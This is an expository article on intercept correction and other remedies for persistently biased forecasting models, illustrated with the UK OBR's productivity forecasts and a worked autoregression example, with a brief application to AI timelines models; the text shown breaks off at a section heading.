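# Intercept correction and other remedies for biased forecasting models, with an application to AI timelines and takeoff speed

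## Forecasting models and the errors they make

A forecasting model is one or more equations that turn past data into a forecast. The forecaster chooses the numbers in the equations to fit the past, then runs the equations forward. A model can fit the past well and still miss in the same direction for years once the world has changed. Econometricians, who apply statistics to economic data, have studied this failure since the 1990s and devised several ways to repair the forecasts without discarding the model. The main one is intercept correction, in which the forecaster adds the model's recent error to its next forecasts. Most evidence on whether this works comes from economics, but the same problem can arise with any model of a changing process, including recent models that predict when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach particular milestones.

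### A forecast that stayed too high

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has been the UK government's official forecaster since 2010. Twice a year it forecasts the economy about five years ahead, and the Chancellor, the finance minister, uses the forecasts to judge whether tax and spending plans stay within the government's own borrowing limits. These forecasts depend heavily on productivity, which is output per hour worked. Before the financial crisis of 2008, productivity grew by 2.1% a year. Growth then almost stopped. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2017) put the average at 0.2% a year over the previous five years. Yet in March 2017 the OBR forecast that underlying productivity growth would recover to 1.8% by 2021, and it had forecast much the same recovery several times before, each time from a later starting point.

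The forecasters expected productivity growth to return towards its historical average because they thought the causes of its weakness were long-lasting but temporary. At first they thought firms were holding on to staff they did not need, but that stopped making sense once firms began hiring again. They then put more weight on damaged banks, which were slow to move money towards better businesses, but productivity stayed weak after the banks recovered. It rose by 1.5% in the year to the end of 2016 but weakened again within months, and the OBR called the episode "yet another false dawn".

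The OBR has since cut its assumption several times. According to its *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* (2025), the assumed medium-term growth rate fell from about 2.2% to 1¼% over ten years. That November, its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) lowered the rate again to 1.0% and acknowledged that productivity had undershot the forecasts despite the earlier cuts. Growth had been around 0.5% a year over the previous 15 years, so even the new figure assumed a recovery. The October *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) estimated that productivity growth half a percentage point below forecast could add £40 billion to borrowing, compared with the £15 billion margin by which the Budget met its main target.

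Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026), in *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR*, a submission to a parliamentary inquiry, attribute the repeated upward bend in the forecasts to the way the OBR's model handles shocks. The Treasury built the core of that model in the 1970s, and after a shock has moved the trend, its equations still return the economy to the old one. The OBR's own account attributes the return to the average to the forecasters' judgement. NIESR's *The Missing Link*, a note from a British economic research institute, likewise traces the errors to an expected return to the mean growth rate. The forecast looks the same whether the return comes from an equation or a committee, but the remedy may differ, because a committee can in principle drop an assumption at one meeting, whereas finding out which equations in a large system have changed can take years of new data.

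The US Congressional Budget Office, the International Monetary Fund and the OECD also had to lower their productivity forecasts, so the problem is not limited to Britain. In *Seeing into the Future*, Castle and Hendry plotted successive forecasts of US output, each running eight quarters ahead, against the actual outcomes. Around the 2008 recession the forecasts stick up from the line of outcomes like spines, so Castle and Hendry call such charts "hedgehog" graphs.

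Up to 2017, the OBR's forecasts of economic growth had been more accurate on average than the Treasury's in the 20 years before the OBR was created. The OBR also prefers to call its misses "differences" rather than "errors", because nobody could have avoided many of them with the information available at the time. That is reasonable for any single forecast, but less so for a run of misses in the same direction. The last miss probably helps with the next forecast if the forecaster has been too high for a decade, but it helps little if the forecaster is too high one year and too low the next.

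### Intercept, slopes and residuals

The OBR's system is far too big to take apart here, and Castle and colleagues do not try. They shrink it to a single equation with an intercept, a feedback coefficient and a random error, which is enough to reproduce the pattern. A small equation of that kind, with made-up numbers, will serve as the running example from here on:

y(t) = 5 + 0.5 × y(t−1) + e(t)

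Here y(t) is the value of a quantity in period t, and y(t−1) is its value one period earlier. The 5 is the intercept, the part of the forecast that does not depend on any input. The 0.5 is a slope, or coefficient, which gives the change in the forecast when the input rises by one. A larger model has many inputs and a slope for each. The last term, e(t), is an unpredictable random shock. In this example the shocks average zero and have a variance of 1, so their squares average 1. Statisticians call this type of equation an autoregression because the variable depends on its own past.

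The series has a mean of 10. If y is 10 and there is no shock, the next value is 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. From any other value, y moves halfway back to 10 each period, apart from the shock. The mean equals the intercept divided by one minus the slope, 5 / (1 − 0.5), so raising the intercept by 1 raises the mean by 2.

Suppose the last observed value is 12, so the forecast for the next period is 5 + 0.5 × 12 = 11. If the next value turns out to be 11.6, the residual, which is the observed value minus the model's value for the same period, is 11.6 − 11 = 0.6. A positive residual means the model's value was too low. The OBR's productivity errors are negative by this convention.

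The last date whose data a forecast uses is its forecast origin, and the forecast horizon is how far past that date the forecast reaches. In the hedgehog graph each spine starts at a forecast origin, and its length is the longest forecast horizon. To look further ahead in the running example, the forecaster feeds each forecast back into the equation as if it were data. With a last value of 12, this gives:

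| Forecast horizon | Forecast | Variance of the forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 11 | 1 |
| 2 periods | 10.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 periods | 10.25 | 1.31 |
| Very long | 10 | 1.33 |

The error variance grows with the horizon because more shocks affect the outcome after the forecast is made. Two periods ahead, the forecast misses all of the second shock and half of the first, and that half adds 0.5² × 1 = 0.25 to the variance. The variance levels off because the effect of each shock fades as the series returns towards 10. Long-horizon forecasts approach the mean from any starting point, which is sensible as long as the mean is still 10. If the mean has moved, which econometricians call a location shift, these forecasts all approach the wrong value.

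In practice, forecasters have to estimate numbers like the 5 and the 0.5 from data. The usual method, least squares, chooses the intercept and slopes that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. In a model with an intercept, this makes the residuals average exactly zero over the data used for the fit, so the model never looks biased on average over that period. A persistent bias shows up only in later data. Econometricians use the term forecast failure when later forecasts are markedly worse than the past fit led people to expect.

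### Squared bias plus variance

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, and the forecast bias is the average error. The usual score for a forecaster is the mean squared forecast error, which is the average of the squared errors. Squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling and gives large errors extra weight.

This score splits neatly into two parts. Write each error as b + u, where b is the bias and u is whatever is left over, so that u averages zero. The square of the error is b² + 2bu + u². Averaged over many forecasts, the middle term vanishes, because b is a fixed number and u averages zero. What remains is b² plus the average of u², and the average of u² is the error variance. Hence:

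mean squared forecast error = bias² + error variance

A forecaster whose four errors are −2.5, −1.5, −3 and −1 has an average error of −2, so the squared bias is 4. Subtracting that average from each error leaves −0.5, 0.5, −1 and 1, whose squares average 0.625. The mean squared error is the sum of the two, 4.625, and bias accounts for about 86% of it.

In real data, bias can account for a large or small share of the mean squared forecast error. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, fitted an autoregression to UK economic growth up to the end of 2007 and used it to forecast annual growth one quarter ahead from the start of 2008 to the middle of 2011. The bias was −1.13 percentage points and the root mean squared forecast error was 1.65, so squared bias made up nearly half of the mean squared error. For UK unemployment between 2009 and 2014, a comparable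 model had a bias of 0.20 and a root mean squared forecast error of 0.90, so the share was about 5%. These shares are rough because the records cover only fourteen quarters and six years. Still, removing the bias could have eliminated much of the squared error in the growth forecasts but almost none in the unemployment forecasts.

Separating bias from variance matters because remedies for bias tend to raise the variance. Suppose a forecast has a bias of 2 and an error variance of 1, so its mean squared error is 2² + 1 = 5. A remedy that removes the bias but doubles the variance lowers the mean squared error to 2. If the bias were only 0.5, the same remedy would raise the mean squared error from 1.25 to 2.

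### "What next?" and "what if?"

A forecaster who cared only about accuracy could replace a badly biased model with a simpler one. *The Past, Present, and Future of Macroeconomic Forecasting* (Diebold, 1997) recounts studies from the early 1970s in which simple statistical extrapolations, which made no assumptions about how the economy worked, often forecast it as well as the large models of the day.

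The simplest such method is trend extrapolation, which carries the recent pace forward. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines the results of many AI tests into one capability score. It finds that the score has been rising by about 0.55 units a year and projects a rise of 1.65 units over three years. This projection can't show how progress would change if developers had half as much computing power, because computing power isn't part of the calculation. The paper warns that the projection leaves out whatever drives the trend.

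The equations in a mechanistic model represent causes, so its user can change a cause and work out what would follow. According to Diebold, conditional forecasts, which assume a particular policy or event, require a structural model, one built on a theory of how the parts of a system affect each other. Forecasts under unchanged policy do not. The OBR needs both kinds of forecast. In November 2025 it estimated that the Budget's measures would raise demand by 0.1% the next year and have no significant effect on output by 2030. It could not have got this estimate from a trend line, even one that tracked productivity well.

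The two kinds of model can't be distinguished by their arithmetic. The 0.5 in the running example could be a mere regularity in the data, or it could represent a real process that brings y back to 10. The second interpretation is justified only if the coefficient would stay at 0.5 when somebody intervened. The economist Robert Lucas made this objection to the large economic models in 1976: their coefficients described how people behaved under the old policies, and people generally change their behaviour when policies change. So a model whose equations look causal may still give poor answers to "what if?" questions. Castle and Hendry warn against the reverse mistake of adopting a rule as a model of the economy, especially for policy, because it forecasts well. Their example is a deliberately simplified rule that beat a conventional model at forecasting UK output from 2008 to 2012.

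AI timelines models estimate when an AI milestone will be reached, as either a single date or a range of dates with probabilities. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and how quickly much stronger systems will follow. It put full automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model with eight parameters, whose median date for the automation of more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. People use such dates to plan. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) urge governments to prepare for early arrival and to agree in advance on the signs that should make them revise their plans. If a model's dates are consistently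 too late, preparations will lag, while dates that are consistently too early may lead governments to waste money and lose credibility by preparing for the wrong years. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts that show how the dates would change under different decisions, which calls for a mechanistic model.

The question is whether a forecaster can use a model's recent errors to correct its forecasts and still keep the model. Among the OBR's critics, Castle and colleagues think that the forecasts can improve quickly, before anyone repairs the equations, and that comparing corrected with uncorrected forecasts would help to show where the equations go wrong. In its note, NIESR instead calls for a better account of what drives productivity, including the effect of public investment. The two approaches are compatible, but only the first is quick. Correcting AI forecasts is harder because almost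 none of the ones that matter can be checked yet. For example, nobody can yet compare a forecast date for the automation of AI research with the actual date. Any correction would have to use errors in forecasts of something already measurable.

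## Which changes make a model fail

A forecaster's recent errors are a guide to the next ones only if their cause persists. The traditional theory of economic forecasting is little help here, because it assumes that the model represents the economy well and that the economy's structure won't change over the forecast horizon. If both were true, the model that best fit the past would give the best forecasts, and forecast failure would be rare. In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, Clements and Hendry (2010) start from weaker assumptions: every model is a simplification and wrong in many ways, and economies sometimes shift abruptly. They find that most faults in a model and most changes in the economy do not lead to errors in the same direction. The "key culprit" is a location shift, a lasting change in a variable's long-run mean or average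 growth rate.

### A wrong model in an unchanged world

Suppose the running series has a second cause, z, that the forecaster doesn't know about:

y(t) = 3 + 0.5 × y(t−1) + z(t−1) + v(t)

Here z has a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.5, and each value is independent of the last. The shock v(t) has a mean of zero and the same variance. A forecaster who fits an equation without z gets an intercept close to 5, because least squares adds the mean of z to the 3. The deviations of z from 2 average zero and end up in the residuals with v(t). The result is the earlier equation, with an intercept of 5, a slope of 0.5 and a shock variance of 1.

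Leaving out z raises the error variance from 0.5 to 1. But the model's residuals also had a variance of 1 in the past, so the forecasts are as accurate as the fit led the forecaster to expect, and they are right on average. Castle and colleagues prove this for any number of omitted variables. Each variable is a mean plus a deviation that averages zero, and the intercept absorbs the effect of the mean. Leaving out a variable can even improve the forecasts if its coefficient is close to zero, since estimating that coefficient adds noise.

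There are two exceptions. A model without an intercept gives biased forecasts of a series whose mean isn't zero. A forecaster who underestimates how uncertain the forecasts are may diagnose a failure when the errors are no larger than before.

### New slopes around the old mean

Changes in the economy need not cause bias either. The running equation can also take this form:

y(t) − 10 = 0.5 × (y(t−1) − 10) + e(t)

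If the slope falls to 0.2 while the mean stays at 10, a forecaster who still uses 0.5 makes an error of −0.3 × (y(t−1) − 10) + e(t). Since y is 10 on average, the first term averages zero and the forecasts stay unbiased. The error variance rises from 1 to 1.12 at first and then settles at about 1.09, an increase too small to notice in a short record.

The mean stayed at 10 only because the intercept in the original equation rose from 5 to 8 when the slope changed. If only the slope had changed, the mean would have fallen to 5 / 0.8 = 6.25, and the forecasts would have been too high by 3 in the first period and by about 1.9 once the series had settled. So changes to the coefficients, however many or large, do little harm to the forecasts unless they also change the mean.

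Hendry and Mizon (2012), in *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*, show this with artificial data. They generated 50 observations from an equation with a slope of 0.8 and one outside variable, halved the slope for five periods near the end, and then restored it. They kept making one-period forecasts with the old equation throughout.

| Change for five periods | Long-run mean | One-period forecasts |
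|---|---|---|
| Slope halved, intercept 0 | Stays at 0 | Almost unaffected |
| Slope halved, intercept 10 | Falls from 50 to 17 | Far too high until the slope recovers |
| Slope halved, intercept raised from 10 to 50, outside variable missing from the model | Stays at 100 | No failure |

In the second case each forecast was higher than the previous outcome even though the series was falling sharply. In the third case almost every part of the model was wrong, but this did no visible harm to the forecasts. Each case is a single random draw, so the exact sizes mean little, but the algebra gives the same pattern. The second case also shows that a failed model can recover without repair if the world changes back.

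### When the mean moves

Now let the average of z rise from 2 to 4. The running series behaves as if its intercept were 7, and its mean moves from 10 to 7 / 0.5 = 14. The forecaster, who has never heard of z, goes on using 5. With the shocks left out, this happens:

| Periods after the shift | Average outcome | Average forecast, made one period earlier | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
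| 2 | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 11.5 | 2 |
| Many | 14 | 12 | 2 |

Every forecast is 2 too low on average, and the mean squared forecast error rises from 1 to 5. From the second period on, the model forecasts a fall while the series is rising, because its forecast is halfway between the last value and 10.

The errors grow with the forecast horizon. From a last value of 14, the forecasts for the next three periods are 12, 11 and 10.5, so the average errors are 2, 3 and 3.5. They approach 4, the full size of the shift. Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, proves this for systems of many variables and shows that the effect of a changed slope fades as the horizon lengthens.

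Including z would have made forecasts one period ahead much better, because they would have used the new, higher values of z. Forecasts two or more periods ahead would also have required a forecast of z, and one based on z's old average would have missed the shift. As Hendry and Mizon point out, a variable that explains past shifts improves forecasts only if the forecaster can also predict that variable's own shifts.

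### The bias of an equilibrium-correction model

Many economic series have no fixed mean because they grow. Economists then often model the growth rate and add a term that keeps the series near its usual relation to another series. Household spending and income are an example. Both grow, but the gap between them tends to return to some normal size. An equilibrium-correction model of spending would be:

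growth(t) = γ + α × (gap(t−1) − μ) + e(t)

Here γ is the average growth rate of spending, the gap is spending relative to income, and μ is the gap's long-run mean. The coefficient α is negative, so spending grows more slowly than usual when it is high relative to income.

Suppose that the average growth rate changes to γ* and the mean gap to μ*, while the forecaster keeps the old values. The forecast error is the difference between two lines:

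outcome: γ* + α × (gap(t−1) − μ*) + e(t)

forecast: γ + α × (gap(t−1) − μ)

The gap itself cancels, and e(t) averages zero. This leaves:

forecast bias = (γ* − γ) − α × (μ* − μ)

Because the gap cancels, the bias doesn't depend on where spending stands or how long ago the shift happened. It stays the same until someone changes γ or μ. The running series is a special case in which γ is 0, α is −0.5 and y takes the place of the gap. Its bias is 0 − (−0.5) × (14 − 10) = 2, as in the table.

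If γ, the average growth rate, falls from 2% to 0.5% a year and nothing else changes, each one-year growth forecast will be 1.5 percentage points too high, and a forecast of the level five years ahead will be about 7.5% too high. The OBR made this kind of error with productivity.

Such a model corrects for any departure of the gap from μ, which is useful while μ is still right. After a shift, the gap settles around a new value, but the model keeps forecasting a return to the old one. The same holds for any model with a fixed long-run solution, including ordinary regressions, autoregressions and most of the large models that central banks use.

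In principle the two parts of the bias could cancel, but Castle and colleagues think this unlikely because a fall in the equilibrium would probably reduce growth too. They also expect most shifts to take time to work through the economy, so the data show a gradual curve instead of the step in the textbook example. That probably makes a shift harder to recognise early.

### Models that matched the past

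The forecaster in this derivation used the true γ, α and μ, so the bias came entirely from the change. A model that matched the past exactly would therefore fail as badly as a rough one with the same long-run mean. Hendry and Mizon trace this to the standard theorem that the best forecast is the average outcome given everything known at the forecast origin. After an unexpected location shift, that average is still centred on the old mean.

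How well a model forecasts is therefore only weak evidence about whether it described the past correctly. A forecast failure also isn't enough to identify which number changed. The mean of the series in the running example would move from 10 to 14 if the intercept rose from 5 to 7, but also if the slope rose from 0.5 to about 0.64. In the second case the average forecast error starts at 1.4 and climbs towards 2, and with shocks of variance 1 it could take many periods to tell the two cases apart.

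Clements and Hendry note that whether a break occurs depends on the model as well as on the world. When z moved, the equation without z broke, but the equation with z continued to hold. A model may seem perfect only because nothing it leaves out has changed so far.

### The sources of forecast error

Clements and Hendry sort forecast errors into seven sources and ask of each whether it averages zero. Hendry and Mizon give the sizes for a one-variable model much like the running example. Here are the sources with numbers from the running example, one period ahead:

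| Source | Example | Average error | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long-run mean changes | From 10 to 14 | 2 | Stays at 1 |
| A slope changes around the same mean | From 0.5 to 0.2 | 0 | Rises to about 1.1 |
| The model's mean was wrong from the start | 8 in the model, 10 in reality | 1 | Stays at 1 |
| A slope was wrong from the start, or a variable is missing | No z in the model | 0 | 1, when 0.5 was possible |
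| The reading at the forecast origin is wrong | 11 on record, 12 in reality | 0.5 | Rises if reading errors vary |
| The forecaster had to estimate the coefficients | A slope of 0.47 instead of 0.5 | About 0 | Rises slightly, less with more data |
| Unpredictable shocks | e(t) | 0 | 1 |

Only three rows have an average error clearly different from zero. A mean that was wrong from the start is usually harmless in practice, because least squares makes the residuals average zero over the data used for the fit. It still biases forecasts when those data contain an earlier shift that the forecaster missed, because a single mean fitted to both periods falls somewhere between the old value and the new one.

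### One surprising figure

Suppose the last value of the running series was 10, so the forecast was 10, and the new figure is 12. The residual is 2. The model's next forecast is 5 + 0.5 × 12 = 11, and whether to correct it depends on what produced the surprise:

| What happened | Average next value | Right correction to 11 | Average residuals that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long-run mean moved to 14 | 13 | Add 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
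| A one-off shock with normal after-effects | 11 | None | 0, 0, 0 |
| A one-off blip without after-effects | 10 | Subtract 1 | −1, 0, 0 |
| A wrong reading, when the true value was 10 | 10 | Subtract 1 | −1, 0, 0 |

The one-off shock and the blip are both outliers, meaning single unusual values. The effect of a one-off shock fades at the series' usual rate, by half each period. A blip, like a month of lost sales during a strike, is gone one period later, but the model still carries half of it forward. The model makes the same error with a wrong reading that statisticians later revise.

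On the day the 12 appears, the forecaster can't tell these cases apart, because the residual is 2 in every row. Yet the forecast should be raised after a location shift and lowered after a blip. If the forecaster adds 2 and the figure was a blip, the next forecast is 13 against an average outcome of 10, an error of 3. With no correction, the error would have been 1. If the forecaster subtracts 1 and the mean has moved, the error is also 3, compared with 2 for no correction.

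Later data can distinguish a shift from an ordinary shock, but slowly. Suppose that an upward shift of this size happens once in 50 periods, and that the only alternative is an ordinary shock from a bell curve with a variance of 1. A residual of 2 is about seven times as likely after a shift as without one, but shifts are so rare that the probability of one is still only about 13%. A second residual of 2 raises it to about 53%, and a third to about 89%. This calculation leaves out the chance that the shift came after the first residual. News from outside the data, such as a report of the strike, can show a forecaster much sooner that a shift has happened.

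A parameter that was wrong from the start, unlike one that shifted, gives no date at which the residuals changed. If the model's mean was always too low, for example, the residuals are mostly positive throughout the data. The correction to the next forecast is the same as after a shift, but the model is easier to repair because all the data can be used to estimate the true mean, rather than only the data since the shift.

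Measurement errors can also persist. Clements and Hendry describe a forecaster who fits a model to fully revised figures but has to forecast from first estimates, because the latest figures are always first estimates. If those are 1 too low on average, forecasts of the running series are on average 0.5 too low every period, although nothing in the economy has changed. Even a long run of errors in one direction therefore doesn't prove a location shift. It is unclear whether first estimates of US output growth have such a persistent bias. Early research found that revisions were largely unpredictable, and later results are more mixed.

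### How often means move

The algebra shows that a shift in the mean would cause persistent bias, but the evidence on how many real failures come from such shifts is weaker. Stock and Watson (1994), in *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, tested 76 monthly US series from 1959 to 1993, individually and in 5,700 pairs in which one series helped predict the other. Structural breaks of some kind were common. For half of the individual series, a test for one break at an unknown date rejected stability at the 5% level. By chance, about 5% of stable series would fail such a test. One test on the pairs rejected stability for over 70% of them at the 10% level. Every interest rate and inflation series failed the single-break test, while the government finance series passed nearly all the tests. The estimated break dates clustered around 1974–75 and 1980–81.

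These results show that relationships change, but they don't show that means change. Stock and Watson also ran tests that add up the residuals over time. After a location shift, the residuals mostly have the same sign, so their sum drifts away from zero and the tests should detect the shift. The tests seldom detected one, and Stock and Watson concluded that "shifts in the intercept are not a major feature" of the data. Hendry and Mizon nonetheless cite the journal version of this study as evidence that unexpected location shifts happen from time to time, a stronger claim than the working paper supports.

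Stock and Watson converted most of the series to growth rates or changes before testing them, which makes a lasting jump in the level of a series appear as a single blip. Their tests could therefore mainly find shifts in average growth, and they provide little evidence about models that tie the levels of series together, such as equilibrium-correction models.

Rossi's survey of the field, *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (2021), finds that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in forecasting performance, and recommends testing the forecasts directly instead of looking for breaks. Clements and Hendry would agree that breaks are not sufficient, since a changed slope around the same mean does little harm. But if breaks are not necessary either, shifts cannot explain every failure. If the variance of the shocks in the running example rose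 from 1 to 4, the mean squared forecast error would rise to 4, not far below the 5 that the location shift produced, but there would be no bias to correct.

Rossi also describes forecasts that did miss in one direction for years. Forecasts of inflation two quarters ahead by the US Federal Reserve and a panel of professional forecasters were too low from 1970 to 1980, then too high for the next two decades. She links the first run of errors to repeated oil price rises that nobody could have forecast. A series of separate shocks can thus produce the same run of errors as a shift in the mean, but the run ends when the shocks do. Raising the forecasts in 1980 by the average error of the 1970s would have made them worse, because the errors then changed sign.

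## Intercept correction

After the mean of the example series moved from 10 to 14, the model with its old intercept of 5 gave forecasts that were 2 too low on average in every period. Intercept correction adds that 2 to the next forecast. Forecasters normally set future shocks to zero. With intercept correction, they set them to the latest residual, or to an average of several, and leave the equation unchanged.

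Without shocks, the forecast in the period of the shift is 10 and the outcome is 12. No correction could have prevented that error, because the data up to the forecast origin showed no change. The next forecast is 11 plus the residual of 2, or 13, which matches the outcome. The one after is 11.5 + 2 = 13.5, which is also right. Adding 2 every period is equivalent to raising the intercept from 5 to 7, which moves the model's long-run mean to 14 without anyone estimating it. If the mean later returned to 10, the corrected forecast would be 2 too high for one period, and then the residual would fall to zero.

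The residual has to come from the uncorrected equation. A forecaster who used the error of the published forecast would see an error of zero after the first successful correction, drop the correction, and miss by 2 again.

### From add factors to a theory

Forecasters corrected intercepts long before anyone had a theory of it. The builders of the large American models of the 1960s and 1970s called these corrections "add factors" or "constant adjustments". Haitovsky, Treyz and Su (1974) explain why forecasters made them in *Introduction and Summary*, the opening chapter of a book on two of these models. A model's residuals might have shown a pattern that the forecaster expected to continue, statisticians might have revised the data so that the equations no longer matched the new level, or the forecaster might have known of something that the model left out. Before a dock strike, for example,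 the forecaster would lower the intercept of the import equation during the strike and raise it afterwards, when the backlog came in.

The dock strike requires judgement because there is no residual to copy yet, but the other two cases can be left to a rule. The Wharton School, which ran one of the two models, used an automatic rule that averaged the last two residuals and applied the same figure at every forecast horizon. The US government's Office of Business Economics, which ran the other, used a rule that shrank the adjustment as the horizon lengthened. Some forecasters made much more extensive adjustments. Haitovsky and colleagues quote an official of the Dutch planning bureau who treated the model's first output as raw material for expert opinion, fed the opinion back into the model, and repeated this until the output and the opinion agreed. All of these practices change the intercepts,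 but only an automatic rule gives the same result regardless of who applies it.

Clements and Hendry trace the recognition of such adjustments back to books by Henri Theil (1961) and Lawrence Klein (1971). Hendry and Clements (1994) set out a general theory in *On a theory of intercept corrections in macro-economic forecasting*, and Clements and Hendry (1998) developed it in *A theory of intercept corrections*. In the developed theory, the right form of correction depends on how the model differs from the economy, how accurate the latest data are, and what the forecaster knows about coming events. Clements and Hendry (1996) give the formulas for bias and variance after a shift in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*.

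### Four ways to carry a correction forward

One period ahead, there is little to decide: the forecaster adds the residual. Further ahead, the forecaster must also decide what to assume about later periods. Clements and Hendry compare four choices:

- a constant correction, which adds the residual at every step on the way to the target date;
- a first-step correction, which adds it once and then lets the equation run;
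- a target-step correction, which runs the equation without any correction and adds the residual to the finished forecast;
- a tailing-off correction, which adds the residual at the first step and a smaller fraction of it at each later step.

Suppose that the running series has settled at its new mean of 14 and the residual is exactly 2. The average outcome in each of the next four periods is then 14. With a tailing-off correction that halves at each step, the forecasts are:

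| Form of correction | 1 period ahead | 2 periods | 3 periods | 4 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 11 | 10.5 | 10.25 |
| Constant | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| First step | 14 | 12 | 11 | 10.5 |
| Target step | 14 | 13 | 12.5 | 12.25 |
| Tailing off | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11.25 |

Only the constant correction stays accurate, because the shift is constant. If only the first step is corrected, the equation moves the forecast back towards 10 from the second step on.

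In practice the residual is never exactly 2. It equals the shift in the intercept plus the latest random shock, and the forecaster can't separate them. To find what this costs, call the shift in the intercept d, the slope s and the variance of the shocks σ². In the running series these are 2, 0.5 and 1. Over h periods the uncorrected forecast accumulates a bias of A × d, where

A = 1 + s + s² + … + s^(h−1)

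For four periods ahead, A is 1.875 and the bias is 3.75. Every form of correction adds some multiple w of the residual to the forecast for the target date. This removes w × d of the bias but also brings in w times the latest shock. If V is the error variance of the uncorrected forecast, then:

bias left = (A − w) × d

error variance = V + w² × σ²

The four forms differ only in w:

| Form of correction | Formula for w | w, 4 periods ahead | Bias left | Error variance | Mean squared forecast error |
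|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 3.75 | 1.33 | 15.4 |
| Constant | A | 1.875 | 0 | 4.84 | 4.8 |
| First step | s^(h−1) | 0.125 | 3.5 | 1.34 | 13.6 |
| Target step | 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 2.33 | 5.4 |
| Tailing off by a factor k | k^(h−1) + s × k^(h−2) + … + s^(h−1) | 0.5 | 2.75 | 1.58 | 9.1 |

These formulas are one-variable versions of Clements and Hendry's, which cover whole systems of equations. In their text, they rank the bias of the first-step and target-step corrections in the opposite order from the table, but their formulas agree with the table.

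If nothing has shifted, every bias in the table is zero, and the variance column gives the mean squared forecast error. A constant correction then raises this error from 1.33 to 4.84. A first-step correction barely raises the error, but it also helps very little beyond the first period after a real shift.

The right correction depends on how long the forecaster expects the cause of the disturbance to last. If a disturbance usually fades by half each period, as when a shortage slowly eases, the best forecast of its future effect also halves each period, so a correction that tails off is right. A first-step correction fits an event that will disturb one more period and then leave only its normal after-effects. A constant correction fits a location shift, which by definition lasts until something else changes.

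Chevillon's (2008) *Multi-Step Forecasting in the Presence of Location Shifts* studies another way to choose the size of the correction. To forecast four periods ahead, the forecaster takes the error in the model's forecast for today made four periods ago and adds it to the new forecast. If all four of those periods came after the shift, the old error contains the full accumulated bias of 3.75, so the corrected forecast is unbiased. The old error also contains as much noise as the new one will, so the variance doubles, to 2.66 in the running series. That is well below the 4.84 of a constant correction based on one residual, but it uses the shocks of four periods rather than one. A constant correction based on the plain average of the same four residuals has a lower variance, 2.21.

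Chevillon also shows that the variance need not rise if the shocks are correlated over time. When a high shock tends to follow another, part of the apparent noise in the last residual helps predict the next error.

### When a correction pays

One period ahead, the arithmetic for the running series is:

| Forecast | Mean squared error after the shift | Mean squared error with no shift |
|---|---|---|
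| Uncorrected | 5 | 1 |
| Last residual added | 2 | 2 |
| Average of four post-shift residuals added | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Adding the last residual to the forecast removes the bias from a shift in the mean, but it also adds a second shock to the forecast error. The corrected forecasts do equally well whether or not the mean has shifted, so the correction works like insurance. If the mean hasn't shifted, the correction raises the expected squared error by the variance of one shock, or by a quarter of that if it uses the average of four residuals.

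The break-even rule follows from comparing the two mean squared errors. With p residuals in the average, all from after the shift, the constant correction removes a squared bias of A² × d² and adds a variance of A² × σ²/p. Correcting is better if the first is larger. A² cancels, which leaves:

correct if the size of the shift in the intercept, d, exceeds σ / √p

Whether a correction helps does not depend on the forecast horizon, so one that improves forecasts one period ahead also improves them ten periods ahead, as long as the shift lasts. With shocks of variance 1, the intercept must have moved by more than 1 for a correction based on a single residual to help, and by more than 0.5 for one based on an average of four. In the running series the mean moves twice as far as the intercept, so the thresholds for the mean are 2 and 1.

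The rule can be applied to the two UK examples given earlier. The forecasts of economic growth from 2008 to 2011 had a bias of −1.13 points, and their errors had a standard deviation of about 1.20. Because the bias is slightly smaller than the standard deviation, correcting by the last residual alone would not quite have improved the forecasts, but correcting by the average of the last two would have. For unemployment from 2009 to 2014, the bias was 0.20 and the standard deviation about 0.88, so the correction would have needed an average of about twenty residuals to improve the forecasts. Both calculations assume that the bias was there from the start and that the errors were otherwise unrelated.

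A forecaster who knew the shift d could do better than the full correction by adding only part of the residual. The best fraction to add one period ahead is d² / (d² + σ²/p). With a shift of 2 and one residual, the fraction is 0.8, which lowers the mean squared error from 2 to 1.8. The gain is small here, but the forecaster should leave out more of the residual when the shift is smaller relative to the noise.

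The average of four does worse soon after a shift than in the table, which assumes that all four residuals come from after the shift. One period after the shift, only one does, so the average contains a quarter of the shift and its mean squared error is 3.5, compared with 2 for the last residual alone. The average's error falls to 2.25 after two periods and 1.5 after three, so it beats the last residual only from the third period. A gradual shift also favours short averages. If the intercept rises by 0.5 every period, the last residual is one period out of date and leaves a bias of 0.5, giving a mean squared error of 2.25. The average of four leaves a bias of 1.25, giving a mean squared error of 2.81. Castle and colleagues expect most shifts to be gradual, so this may be the more common case.

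The forecaster still doesn't know whether a shift has happened. In the earlier calculation, where shifts of 2 occur once in 50 periods, the probability of a shift after a single residual of 2 was only 13%. Adding the full 2 would then give an expected squared error of about 4.5, compared with 1.5 for doing nothing. After a second such residual, the probability is 53% and the errors are nearly equal, at about 2.9 with the correction and 3.1 without it. After a third, they are about 1.4 and 4.6. The break-even rule still holds, but it applies to shifts that have already happened. When shifts are rare, a forecaster who corrects after every surprise will mostly be correcting for noise. The forecaster could instead add the residual times the probability of a shift, which is about 0.26 after one residual of 2.

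### Early tests on American models

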